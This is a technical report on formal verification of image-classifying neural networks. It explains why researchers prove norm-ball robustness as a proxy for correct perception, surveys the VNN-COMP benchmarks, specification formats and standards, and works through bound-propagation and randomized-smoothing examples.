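# Norm-ball robustness as a stand-in for correct perception in neural network verification

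## What is norm-ball robustness, and what would correct perception be?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a neural network behaves on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody has tried. It grew out of software verification, in which an engineer writes down what a program must do and then proves that the program does it. This is difficult for vision networks, which pick out pedestrians, road signs or tumours in images, because nobody has written down, in a form that a proof could use, what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian. Researchers therefore mostly prove norm-ball robustness instead, which means that the network's answer stays the same when the pixels of a particular image change by no more than a small amount. The original motive was the discovery of adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to notice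 that still flip a network's answer.

### Images, classifiers and specifications

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Each MNIST image is 28 × 28 pixels, so it becomes a list of 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, so a 32 × 32 colour image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

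A classifier is a function f that takes such a list x and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes f through a long series of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps that produces one score per label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score. The weights come from training on example images with known labels. After training, f is an explicit arithmetic function, so we can prove theorems about it.

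In verification, the statement to be proved is the specification, a precise account of what a system must do. Albarghouthi's book and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) both build it from a condition on the input and a condition on the output. Whenever the input meets its condition, the output must meet the other. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network satisfies the specification. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample (an input that meets the input condition but whose output violates the output condition), or no conclusion. A proof covers every image that meets the input condition, whereas testing runs the network on one image at a time.

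### Measuring a change to an image

For robustness, the input condition is "close to this image", so closeness needs a definition. Let δ be the list of differences, value by value, between an altered image and the original. A norm, written ‖δ‖, gives that change a single size. Three measures are common:

- L∞ is the largest change to any one value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).
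- L0 is the number of values that change at all, by however much. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count, but everybody calls it one.)

The norm ball, or ε-ball, around an image x is the set of all images x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In the L∞ case the ball is a box, since each value may change independently by up to ε.

The choice of distance measure determines which changes count as small. Albarghouthi compares a handwritten 7 with a copy that has one white dot in its black background. The dot changes a single pixel from 0 to 1, so the two images are at distance 1 in both L∞ and L2. An L∞ ball of radius 1 is useless here because it contains every possible image, including all-black and all-white ones. An L2 ball of radius 1 is much smaller. It allows one pixel to change from black to white, or all 784 pixels to change by 1/28 each, but not both. L∞ therefore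 suits faint noise spread over the whole image, while L2 or L0 suits damage to a few spots. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the "vast majority" of work uses L∞.

A typical radius for small colour images is ε = 8/255. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this ε lets each of the 3,072 values change by up to 8 steps in either direction, about 3% of the full range. The alteration is faint, but with up to 17 settings for each value, the ball around one image can hold 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, distinct images. Testing could never cover them all, so a proof over the whole ball is a real achievement.

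### Robustness and correctness as formulas

Two more terms make it possible to state what one would like to prove. The operating domain D is the range of conditions and scenes in which a perception system is meant to work; for a pedestrian detector on a city bus, it might be streets by day and at dusk, in rain but not in snow. The labelling oracle O is an idealised source of the right answer for any image. In practice human judgement stands in for it. The two properties are then:

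A network f is robust if f(x + δ) = y for every dataset image x with label y and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. It is correct if f(x) = O(x) for every image x in D.

The formulas for robustness and correct perception look alike, but a verifier can work with only the robustness formula, because everything in it is available as data. The images and labels are stored in a file, ε is a number, and the norm is a line of algebra. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, a common language for passing such properties to verifiers.

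A verifier cannot take the correctness formula as input because neither D nor O has a formula of its own. For D, an engineer can describe "streets at dusk in rain" in English, but not as constraints on 3,072 numbers that admit the street scenes and exclude everything else. For O, Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that anyone able to write down when a picture shows a dog and when a cat would probably not need a neural network. Seshia, Desai and colleagues take much the same view in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, saying that for any task that imitates human perception, a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write. The difficulty is inherent, since people turn to machine learning precisely for functions they cannot define.

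Human annotators can approximate O, but only one image at a time, and a proof needs the answer on all of D at once. Replacing O with a second, better network would produce a formula that a verifier could in principle work on, but the theorem would show only that the two networks agree, not that the better one is right. A realistic requirement would allow a small rate of errors, but the obstacle would remain because that rate is still taken over D and measured against O.

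The difficulty of specifying correct behavior comes more from images than from neural networks as such, because a single pixel value means nothing on its own. Albarghouthi gives the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network that takes a few physical quantities as inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. An expert can write a sensible requirement for this network directly: if the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away and the speeds lie in certain ranges, the score for one particular action must stay below a threshold. This rule covers only part of what the network should do, but every symbol in it means something.

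### When robustness would yield correctness

Robustness would still be a perfectly good substitute if it implied correctness, and under three conditions it does:

1. The balls cover the domain: every image in D lies within ε of some dataset image.
2. The right label is constant inside each ball: O gives the same answer for every image in D that the ball contains as it gives for the image at the centre.
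3. The dataset labels are right: y = O(x) for every dataset image x.

For any image z in D, some dataset image x, with label y, lies within ε of z, because the balls cover the domain. Robustness gives f(z) = y. The dataset labels are right, so y = O(x), and the right label is constant inside the ball, so O(x) = O(z). Therefore f(z) = O(z), so f is correct on D.

Each condition supports a different step of the argument, so the argument fails if any condition does. The network might still be correct on z, but the proof of robustness would no longer be the reason. Covering concerns D and the other two conditions concern O, so no verifier can check them, for the same reason that no verifier can check correctness itself. Support for them must come from measurement, human judgement or argument, and a robustness proof read as a claim about perception is subject to the uncertainty of that support.

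### Same answer or right answer

Published definitions of robustness differ on whether the network's answer must be correct. The formula above requires the correct label y throughout the ball. Many papers require only that the answer match the one at the centre, f(x + δ) = f(x); *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) is a recent example. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign everywhere in the ball satisfies this second definition. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with robustness guarantees built in, says explicitly that such a guarantee shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct.

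A system on the road can check only the weaker version, "same answer as at x", while running, because it has no label for the image in front of it. On a labeled dataset, the correct-label version holds exactly when the same-answer version holds and the network is right at x.

Another variant compares the network's raw scores instead of its final label. The two definitions can give very different results for the same network. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, and ran a verifier on them. For one network, the verifier proved on 100% of test images that the scores throughout the ball stayed within a set tolerance of the scores at x, but it could prove the label correct throughout the ball on only 34%. Some of the gap may come from images that the network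 misclassified to begin with, and some from images where two labels scored so closely that a shift within the tolerance was enough to swap them.

### Local and global robustness

All of these are local properties because they concern the neighbourhood of a particular image. Norm-ball robustness over a dataset is local robustness at each image in the dataset. Katz, Barrett and colleagues pointed out early, in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), that a local result need not carry over to points that nobody has checked. Global robustness is meant to cover all inputs together.

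A classifier cannot be norm-ball robust around every image unless it gives every image the same label, which would make it useless. Suppose f labels one image "cat" and another "dog", and we gradually morph the first into the second in steps smaller than ε. If f were robust around every image, no step could change the label, so f would have to label the final image "cat" as well, which contradicts the assumption. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that this kind of robustness hardly ever occurs, because two regions with different labels would need a strip between them in which either label is acceptable.

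Researchers have repaired the definition in several ways. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra answer that means "cannot certify" and requires only that two images within ε of each other never receive different ordinary labels. Katz and colleagues instead require that the network's confidence in each label differ by less than a fixed amount between any two nearby inputs in a chosen region. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) found no agreed definition. The repaired versions also take a lot of computation to prove, because they compare two runs of the network and neither input is fixed. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification* reports that global verifiers still cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can, and that researchers commonly estimate global robustness from the balls around a set of inputs. Even a successful global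 proof would only establish stability, and would give no more information about O than a local proof does.

### Outputs other than a single label

Classification is the simplest case, because two labels are either equal or not. In regression the network returns a number, for instance the distance to a lane marking, and exact equality is the wrong demand. Robustness then means that the output moves by no more than a tolerance. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks a property of this kind around each training point of a flight controller. Correctness becomes a tolerance too, and the condition that the right label is constant inside the ball turns into a limit on how far the right answer can vary there. For an image z in the ball around x, the errors add up:

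> |f(z) − O(z)| ≤ |f(z) − f(x)| + |f(x) − O(x)| + |O(x) − O(z)|.

A robustness proof bounds only the first term on the right. The second is the network's error on the dataset image, and the third is the change in the true answer between the two images.

Correctness is harder to specify for object detection. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score, and the list can grow or shrink. Brau and colleagues mention that small perturbations can shift boxes or make them collapse. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how much a box may move before it counts as a different box, whether a missing box is worse than an extra one, and how to handle two pedestrians who overlap. Box movement is usually measured by dividing the area that two boxes share by the area that they cover together. These decisions replace the single equation f(x + δ) = y, and the theorem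 to be proved depends on them.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarize a classifier's results in one figure, certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier has proved robustness in the stated ball. Suppose a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and the verifier proves robustness for 6,000 of those. Accuracy is 90% and certified accuracy is 60%. An image does not count if the network gives it the same wrong label throughout the ball, so certified accuracy uses the correct-label version of robustness.

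Brau and colleagues distinguish certified accuracy from robust accuracy, which is the probability that the network is both correct and robust on an image drawn from the same source as the test set. On any given test set, certified accuracy can understate but never overstate the share of images on which the network is both correct and robust, because a ball on which the verifier reaches no conclusion counts as a failure even when it contains no counterexample. The 3,000 images in the example that the network labels correctly but the verifier does not certify may therefore include both real weaknesses and cases where the verifier could not complete a proof. A better verifier or a smaller ε can raise certified accuracy without any change to the network, and at ε = 0 the requirement reduces to ordinary accuracy. Certified accuracy therefore has no definite meaning unless the norm, radius and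 dataset are given.

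## Why did verification researchers choose this property?

Before the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers verified properties of neural networks that were unrelated to small changes in images. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, took a very small network from a robot-arm application and checked that its output stayed between given limits for every input in its range. An engineer could supply those limits because the output was a physical quantity. Norm-ball robustness came a few years later, from research on image classifiers.

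### From adversarial examples to a formula

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier give a chosen wrong label l to an image x with m pixel values:

> minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Szegedy and colleagues could solve this problem only approximately, but the changes they found were too small to see, and many also fooled networks that had been trained separately. Their paper contains an early statement of the assumption behind the norm ball. People had expected a good vision model to give the right class everywhere within a small enough radius of a training image, since imperceptible changes do not normally alter what an image shows. Szegedy and colleagues presented this as a reasonable expectation that networks turned out to violate, not as a definition of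 correct vision.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the L∞ norm and justified it by how digital images store brightness. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should give the same answer for two images whose values all differ by less than that. They also explained how such small changes add up in a neuron, which computes a weighted sum w·x. If every input moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum rises by ε Σ|wᵢ|, which grows with the number of inputs. The storage argument supports a radius of about 1/255, but the common radius of 8/255 needs a different argument, for example that a person would still give the same answer.

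Researchers soon moved from attacks to specifications. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues (2016) defined a network's robustness at an image as the smallest ε at which some image in the L∞ ball gets a different label. Over a dataset, they reported how often that value falls below a chosen radius, and its average when it does. An exact calculation took too long, so they searched only the region around each image in which the network behaves as a linear function. This gave them an estimate of the quantity that verifiers now try to bound by proof.

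Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2017), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, called a single classification decision safe if the label stays the same throughout a small neighbourhood of the image. They had in mind scratches and changes in camera angle or lighting, none of which would alter the label a person gives. Even this early definition covered only some of those changes. A small neighbourhood in pixel space contains some faint scratches and slight changes of lighting, but a visible turn of the camera falls outside it because edges move across the image and many pixels change by a large amount.

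### ACAS Xu, where real requirements existed

Also in 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a solver for networks built from ReLUs, non-linear functions that replace negative numbers with zero. Their main test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and the source of the 55,947-foot rule in the previous section. ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a very large table of scores, and engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory.

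Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the two speeds. It returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the lowest score determines the advice. Katz and colleagues could therefore write requirements that a pilot would recognise. For example, if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on the field's annual contest, describes the problem set researchers still use. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems.

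These ten properties are only a partial specification, since they don't determine the right advice in many situations. But unlike builders of image classifiers, the engineers had a reference answer for each aircraft state listed in the original table.

*Reluplex* also tests robustness, checking whether one ACAS Xu network's advice stays the same within several radii of five input points. These checks supplemented the written requirements for ACAS Xu. Image networks had no written requirements, so robustness was the property left to verify.

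### Which reasons do authors give?

Researchers state two reasons for the choice. The first is adversarial examples, and the papers by Bastani, Huang and their colleagues present their work as a response to them. The second is the lack of an alternative. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for writing specifications, attributes the emphasis on local robustness to high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. It says that functional specifications for such inputs are often impractical or impossible to write, whereas local robustness "remains applicable and well-defined".

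Both explanations are true, but neither explains why researchers chose the norm ball in particular. A photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign after a small rotation or under a brighter sun, so the dataset label carries over to those changes just as well. The threat argument also covers less than it seems to. One VNN-COMP benchmark (a set of related problems on which verifiers compete) consists of traffic-sign classifiers. Its proposers cite adversarial examples and partly hidden signs as motivation, and they mention perspective, shade, faded colours and lighting as difficulties in the data, but the property to be proved is L∞ robustness. The largest of the three networks scores 96.45% on German signs, 88.17% on Belgian ones and 81.50% on Chinese ones, but every ball in the benchmark surrounds a German test image.

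Researchers seldom say why they chose norm-ball robustness over other properties, so the reasons given here are inferred from how they work.

The strongest of these reasons is that the L∞ ball suits the solvers. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every i, which gives two linear inequalities per pixel value. Solvers like *Reluplex* accept constraints of this form. An L2 ball requires Σ δᵢ² ≤ ε², which is quadratic, and a rotation involves sines, cosines and interpolation between pixels. This explains why researchers preferred L∞ to L2 and rotation. It does not fully explain why they neglected brightness, because adding one constant to every pixel is also a linear operation. Convenience was not the only consideration either, since Goodfellow and colleagues had an argument for L∞ that did not involve solvers.

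Another reason is that researchers can generate as many problems as they want from a labelled dataset, a norm and a radius, without an expert. The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 problems, made from three networks, three images for each network and five radii. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new benchmark for which Kaulen ran a verifier on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, or 60,000 problems. By contrast, ACAS Xu has had the same ten properties since 2017.

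The radius also lets people who build solvers adjust a problem's difficulty. A problem that every tool solves, or that none does, can't show which tool is better. The benchmark of vision transformers (a newer type of image network) uses images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 1/255. To avoid problems that were too easy or impossible to verify, its proposers removed every image that a basic method could already certify and every image for which an attack had found a counterexample. The benchmark's two networks label only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which would disqualify them as perception systems but doesn't matter for comparing verifiers.

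Comparability is the weakest of the reasons people might suggest. The organisers of VNN-COMP say its purpose is objective comparison, but any fixed set of specifications allows that, and researchers have compared verifiers on ACAS Xu for years. The advantage of robustness is that it makes comparison easy on any new network and dataset.

### VNN-LIB: a format built around boxes

Shared tools then made the choice hard to reverse. The most important is the specification language VNN-LIB. The network itself sits in a separate file, in a common exchange format called ONNX. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, names that begin with X stand for the network's inputs and names that begin with Y stand for its outputs. The file describes a counterexample, and the verifier looks for one. For an MNIST image x of a 7, the content is:

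> for each of the 784 pixels i: xᵢ − ε ≤ Xᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε;
>
> and Y₀ ≥ Y₇, or Y₁ ≥ Y₇, and so on through every digit except 7.

If the verifier finds values that satisfy all of these constraints, it has found an image in the ball for which some other digit scores at least as high as 7. If it shows that no such values exist, it has proved robustness. The file needs 1,568 bounds for this small image, and a program writes them from the pixel values and ε.

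Alberti and colleagues attribute VNN-LIB's design to the community's existing focus on local robustness. The format then favoured other properties of the same form. They say a VNN-LIB specification can bound individual inputs and outputs and require one output to be smaller than others, but cannot describe a relation between two networks.

Robustness can be specified in VNN-LIB without changing the network, while researchers with other kinds of properties have had to do extra work to modify the network to fit the format. In one benchmark, networks predict how to run a power grid, and the requirements involve sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB cannot express. The proposers therefore built the requirements into the network as extra layers, and the VNN-LIB file only limits the size of the violation. In another benchmark, LinearizeNN, the allowed output depends on the input, so the proposers added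 a connection that copies the input to the output, where the specification can refer to both.

### VNN-COMP: the annual competition

According to its website, VNN-COMP grew out of a workshop in 2019 and held its first contest in 2020. Researchers propose benchmarks, other researchers submit verifiers, and the organisers run every verifier on rented machines of equal cost. Under the rules that Kaulen and colleagues set out, a verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for running out of time. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The problems in a benchmark may take at most about six hours in total. Benchmarks that at least half of the tool teams vote for enter the regular track, and the rest go to an extended track.

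The competition indirectly favours robustness by asking proposers for a program that generates problems from a random seed. Tool teams settle their parameters before the final problems become public, so the seeds prevent them from tuning a tool to known cases. It is easy to draw random images from a test set and put a box around each, but requirements of the ACAS Xu kind can't be drawn at random because someone has to think of each one.

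A benchmark from Collins Aerospace contains both kinds. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings. A script generates the robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test points. Monotonicity means the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain inputs rise. The "if-then" properties are a short fixed list, and each requires the estimate to lie in a certain range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

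Benchmarks also tend to be reused. The 2025 benchmarks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two image datasets with more classes than CIFAR-10, both come from the 2022 competition, although the CIFAR-100 one now uses two networks instead of four. A team whose tool already works on a benchmark has good reason to vote for it again.

### What the 2025 benchmarks ask for

The competition's catalogue shows that the field works on properties other than norm-ball robustness. The table sorts the 25 scored benchmarks of 2025 by the property their proposers describe.

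| Kind of property | Regular | Extended | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel box around a dataset image | 3 | 4 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA; vision transformers, VGGNet16, traffic signs, YOLO |
| Camera movement, or images from a generative model | 4 | 0 | MetaRoom, cGAN, distribution shift, LinearizeNN |
| Requirements on physical or engineering quantities | 4 | 2 | ACAS Xu, Collins remaining life, NN4Sys, cersyve; power grid, LSNC-ReLU |
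| Boxes around reworded sentences | 1 | 0 | safeNLP |
| Tests of the verifiers themselves | 3 | 1 | SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench, TLL; Relusplitter |
| No description in the competition report | 1 | 2 | MalBeWare; Collins Aerospace, CCTSDB |
| Total | 16 | 9 | |

Seven of the 25 benchmarks use pixel boxes around dataset images, three in the regular track and four in the extended one. The descriptions of the vision transformer, VGGNet16 and traffic-sign benchmarks name L∞. For the other four, the box is inferred from descriptions that mention sets of images, bounded perturbations or methods that work on such boxes. Some VGGNet16 problems change only one pixel, which is still a box but has zero width at every other pixel.

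The count could be somewhat higher. Relusplitter rewrites older problems to make them harder, and some of those problems involve image classifiers. Three benchmarks have no description, although one of them, CCTSDB, has only two effective inputs, so it cannot involve independent changes to every pixel.

Seven out of 25 is a minority, and the engineering group is nearly as large. That group includes database systems (NN4Sys) and safety or stability guarantees for controllers (cersyve and LSNC-ReLU), but all of its networks take measurements, loads or other meaningful quantities as input. Among the benchmarks whose networks take images, leaving out the verifier tests and the benchmarks without a description, eight specify the set of input images directly instead of through a generative model. In all eight, that set is a box of pixel values.

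The eighth, MetaRoom, has a requirement about camera movement. Its proposers calculated the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves very slightly, and wrote those limits into the file. The verifier therefore receives a pixel box, which also contains combinations of pixel values that no camera position would produce.

The distribution-shift team writes that it proposed its benchmark because researchers study robustness to handcrafted changes, such as norm-bounded ones, more often than robustness to shifts that occur in the real world. The cersyve team says that most existing benchmarks cover only small disturbances around data points or only part of the possible inputs.

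### The CAISAR complaint and VNN-LIB 2.0

Alberti and colleagues make this complaint more generally. They acknowledge work on fairness, semantic changes and explanations, but say the field "remains primarily centered on robustness properties". They add that even the winning tools of VNN-COMP cannot handle properties that involve several networks. Their platform, CAISAR, has a richer specification language and rewrites specifications into queries that existing verifiers accept. It does this partly by editing the network automatically, similar to what benchmark proposers had been doing by hand.

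Judging by the 2025 catalogue, the complaint is too broad for the competition as a whole but about right for vision. More expressive languages help with only part of the problem. One of CAISAR's own examples passes a perturbed dataset input through two networks in a row and requires a particular label at the end. The format could not previously express this property, but the input condition is still a small box around a data point.

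VNN-LIB itself has since changed. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the language a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning, both of which version 1.0 lacked. They also widen what people can write:

- A specification can mention several networks, or the same network several times.
- Networks can have several inputs and outputs, for instance an image together with data about it.
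- Conditions can refer to values inside the network as well as to its final output.
- The author declares the type of number, which shows whether the proof is about exact arithmetic or about the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

Global robustness and monotonicity both compare two runs of the same network, so they can be expressed directly by using one network twice. Using two networks with the same structure but different weights makes it possible to compare a network before and after retraining.

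None of this supplies the labelling oracle O. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query still consists of arithmetic conditions on the numbers in a network. Using a second network as a reference can prove only that the two networks agree.

The 2026 competition was the first to use the new language, VNN-LIB 2.0. Ladner and colleagues list 24 regular benchmarks, all available in the new language, and 6 extended ones, four of which are available only in that language. Two of those four are variants of ACAS Xu whose names suggest they concern monotonicity and networks of identical structure. The other two are a cruise-control benchmark and one with several kinds of input.

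All seven pixel-box benchmarks from 2025 returned, and the one built on Kaulen's 60,000 problems joined them. All eight were in the regular track, and together they made up 975 of the 3,618 problems, or about 27%. Thirteen tools took part. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, and Vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

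### What standards and certifiers ask for

Research habits would matter less if regulators accepted a robustness proof as evidence of correct perception. The main documents do not.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), an international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, deals with four kinds of property. Stability means that the output stays the same, or within a tolerance, over a chosen region of inputs. Norm-ball robustness is a case of stability. Sensitivity concerns how strongly the output varies with the inputs, relevance concerns which inputs drive the result, and reachability concerns which outputs or states the network can lead to. Because the standard is about robustness, a developer who follows it still has to show by other means that the network gives right answers.

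The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives broader guidance in its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). EASA asks companies that want approval for machine learning in aviation to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data are complete and representative for those conditions, measure performance on separate test data, and argue that the performance will carry over to new inputs. It also asks them to check stability under small changes and robustness in adverse conditions. In this report's terms, EASA asks for evidence about the operating domain D and about agreement with the right answers O, and a norm-ball proof supplies neither.

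*Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023), by EASA and Collins Aerospace, treats proofs as a way to meet some of these objectives, alongside testing and data analysis. Its worked example is a network that estimates remaining useful life, the same application as in the Collins benchmark. When proposing that benchmark, Collins called assessing "correctness and robustness" a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions, which treats the two as separate matters.

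The application makes the benchmark's properties easier to judge. Kaulen and colleagues report robustness problems in which 2 to 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%, alongside the monotonicity and if-then requirements. An engineer can judge whether a 40% error in a sensor reading is plausible and whether the estimated life should then rise or fall. The example that an aviation regulator and a manufacturer chose for formal methods is thus closer to ACAS Xu than to a camera-based system, and it doesn't establish the equivalent requirements for a network that processes images of a runway.

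## How is norm-ball robustness proved, and how much has been proved?

A classifier picks the label with the highest score, so it is robust on a norm ball if the correct label's score stays above every other label's score throughout the ball. The margin over another label is the correct label's score minus that label's score. Computing the exact minimum of each margin over the ball takes too long for most large networks, so verifiers usually compute a lower bound, a number that the margin cannot fall below. If the lower bound is positive for every other label, the network is proved robust on that ball.

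### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and two labels:

> h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and m is the margin of the correct label. At the "image" (0.6, 0.4), h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.2, so m = 0.3 and the network labels it correctly. The network is robust there if m stays positive whenever each input changes by at most ε.

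Interval bound propagation carries a range of values through the network, one step at a time. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sum then lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and their difference between 0 and 0.4. Neither can be negative, so ReLU doesn't change either range. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove robustness. It isn't a counterexample either, because no single input produces it. For h₁ to be as low as 0.8, x₁ must be 0.5, but for h₂ to be as high as 0.4, x₁ must be 0.7. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the two neurons share their inputs.

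Linear bound propagation keeps that information by tracking formulas instead of ranges. Throughout this ball, h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so x₁ cancels and m = 2x₂ − 0.5. The smallest possible x₂ is 0.3, so m ≥ 0.1 and the network is robust at ε = 0.1.

The network is not robust at ε = 0.2. The ball contains the point (0.6, 0.2), where h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 0.4 and m = −0.1, so the network assigns that point the other label.

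### Branch and bound

The linear formula was exact at ε = 0.1 only because neither ReLU set any input to zero. In a slightly larger ball, x₁ − x₂ can be positive or negative. The second neuron is then unstable, which means its ReLU passes some inputs through and sets others to zero, so no single linear formula describes the neuron.

Linear bound propagation handles an unstable neuron by enclosing the ReLU between straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

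> ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

At ε = 0.14, z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.08 and 0.48, so h₂ ≤ (6/7)(x₁ − x₂ + 0.08). Substituting this into the margin gives a linear formula in x₁ and x₂ whose lowest value in the ball is −0.02. This is much better than the interval bound of −0.26, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove robustness.

Branch and bound splits the problem into two cases. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the ReLU leaves its input unchanged, and m = 2x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0.02. When x₁ < x₂, h₂ is zero, and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 ≥ 0.22. The cases cover the whole ball and both bounds are positive, so the network is robust at ε = 0.14.

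| ε | Interval bound on m | Linear bound on m | True minimum of m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Linear bounds prove robustness |
| 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Branch and bound proves robustness |
| 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 | Counterexample at (0.6, 0.2) |

For this network, the true minimum is 0.3 − 2ε and the interval bound is 0.3 − 4ε. Intervals can therefore prove robustness only for radii below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15. In a deep network, the loss of precision builds up from layer to layer.

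Splitting also becomes slow, because each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, and 30 of them can give over a billion. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast on every network. Good solvers avoid most of the cases by choosing carefully which neuron to split and by abandoning a branch as soon as its bound is positive. In α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 competition, the α part adjusts the enclosing lines to tighten the bound as much as possible, and the β part feeds information from each split back into the bounds. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools are converging on this combination of linear bounds and branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

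Verification is still slow. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification* presents BaVerLy, a tool that verifies several similar balls together and separates out any ball that causes the joint proof to fail. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the balls one by one, and in the best case it cut the total running time from 24 hours to 6.

### Sound and complete verifiers

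A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, since they failed to prove a true property at ε = 0.14. Branch and bound is both sound and complete for ReLU networks if it has unlimited time and makes no arithmetic errors. In practice every tool has a time limit, so even a complete verifier often ends without an answer.

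The advantage of a proof over a test is soundness. Szász and colleagues point out that a program can easily be complete without being sound, because it only has to search for counterexamples and report "robust" whenever it finds none. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP 2025 entrant, worked in much this way. It sampled inputs in the ball, refined the worst of them and, if it found no counterexample, reported a result that its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound". Across the regular track it gave 55 wrong answers under one scoring rule and 437 under a more lenient test for valid counterexamples.

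### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation struggles with very large networks because it has to follow every layer. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network. It replaces the classifier f with a new classifier g, where g(x) is the label that f gives most often to copies of x with random noise added to every pixel value. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and f gives the noisy copies label A with probability p, where p is more than one half. Then g gives label A to every image within L2 distance

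> R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving x shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some may leave the region that f labels A. For a given p, the region that loses copies fastest has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. A share p of the cloud lies on the near side of this boundary, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. Label A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, so R = σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25, R is about 0.32 when p = 0.9 and about 0.58 when p = 0.99.

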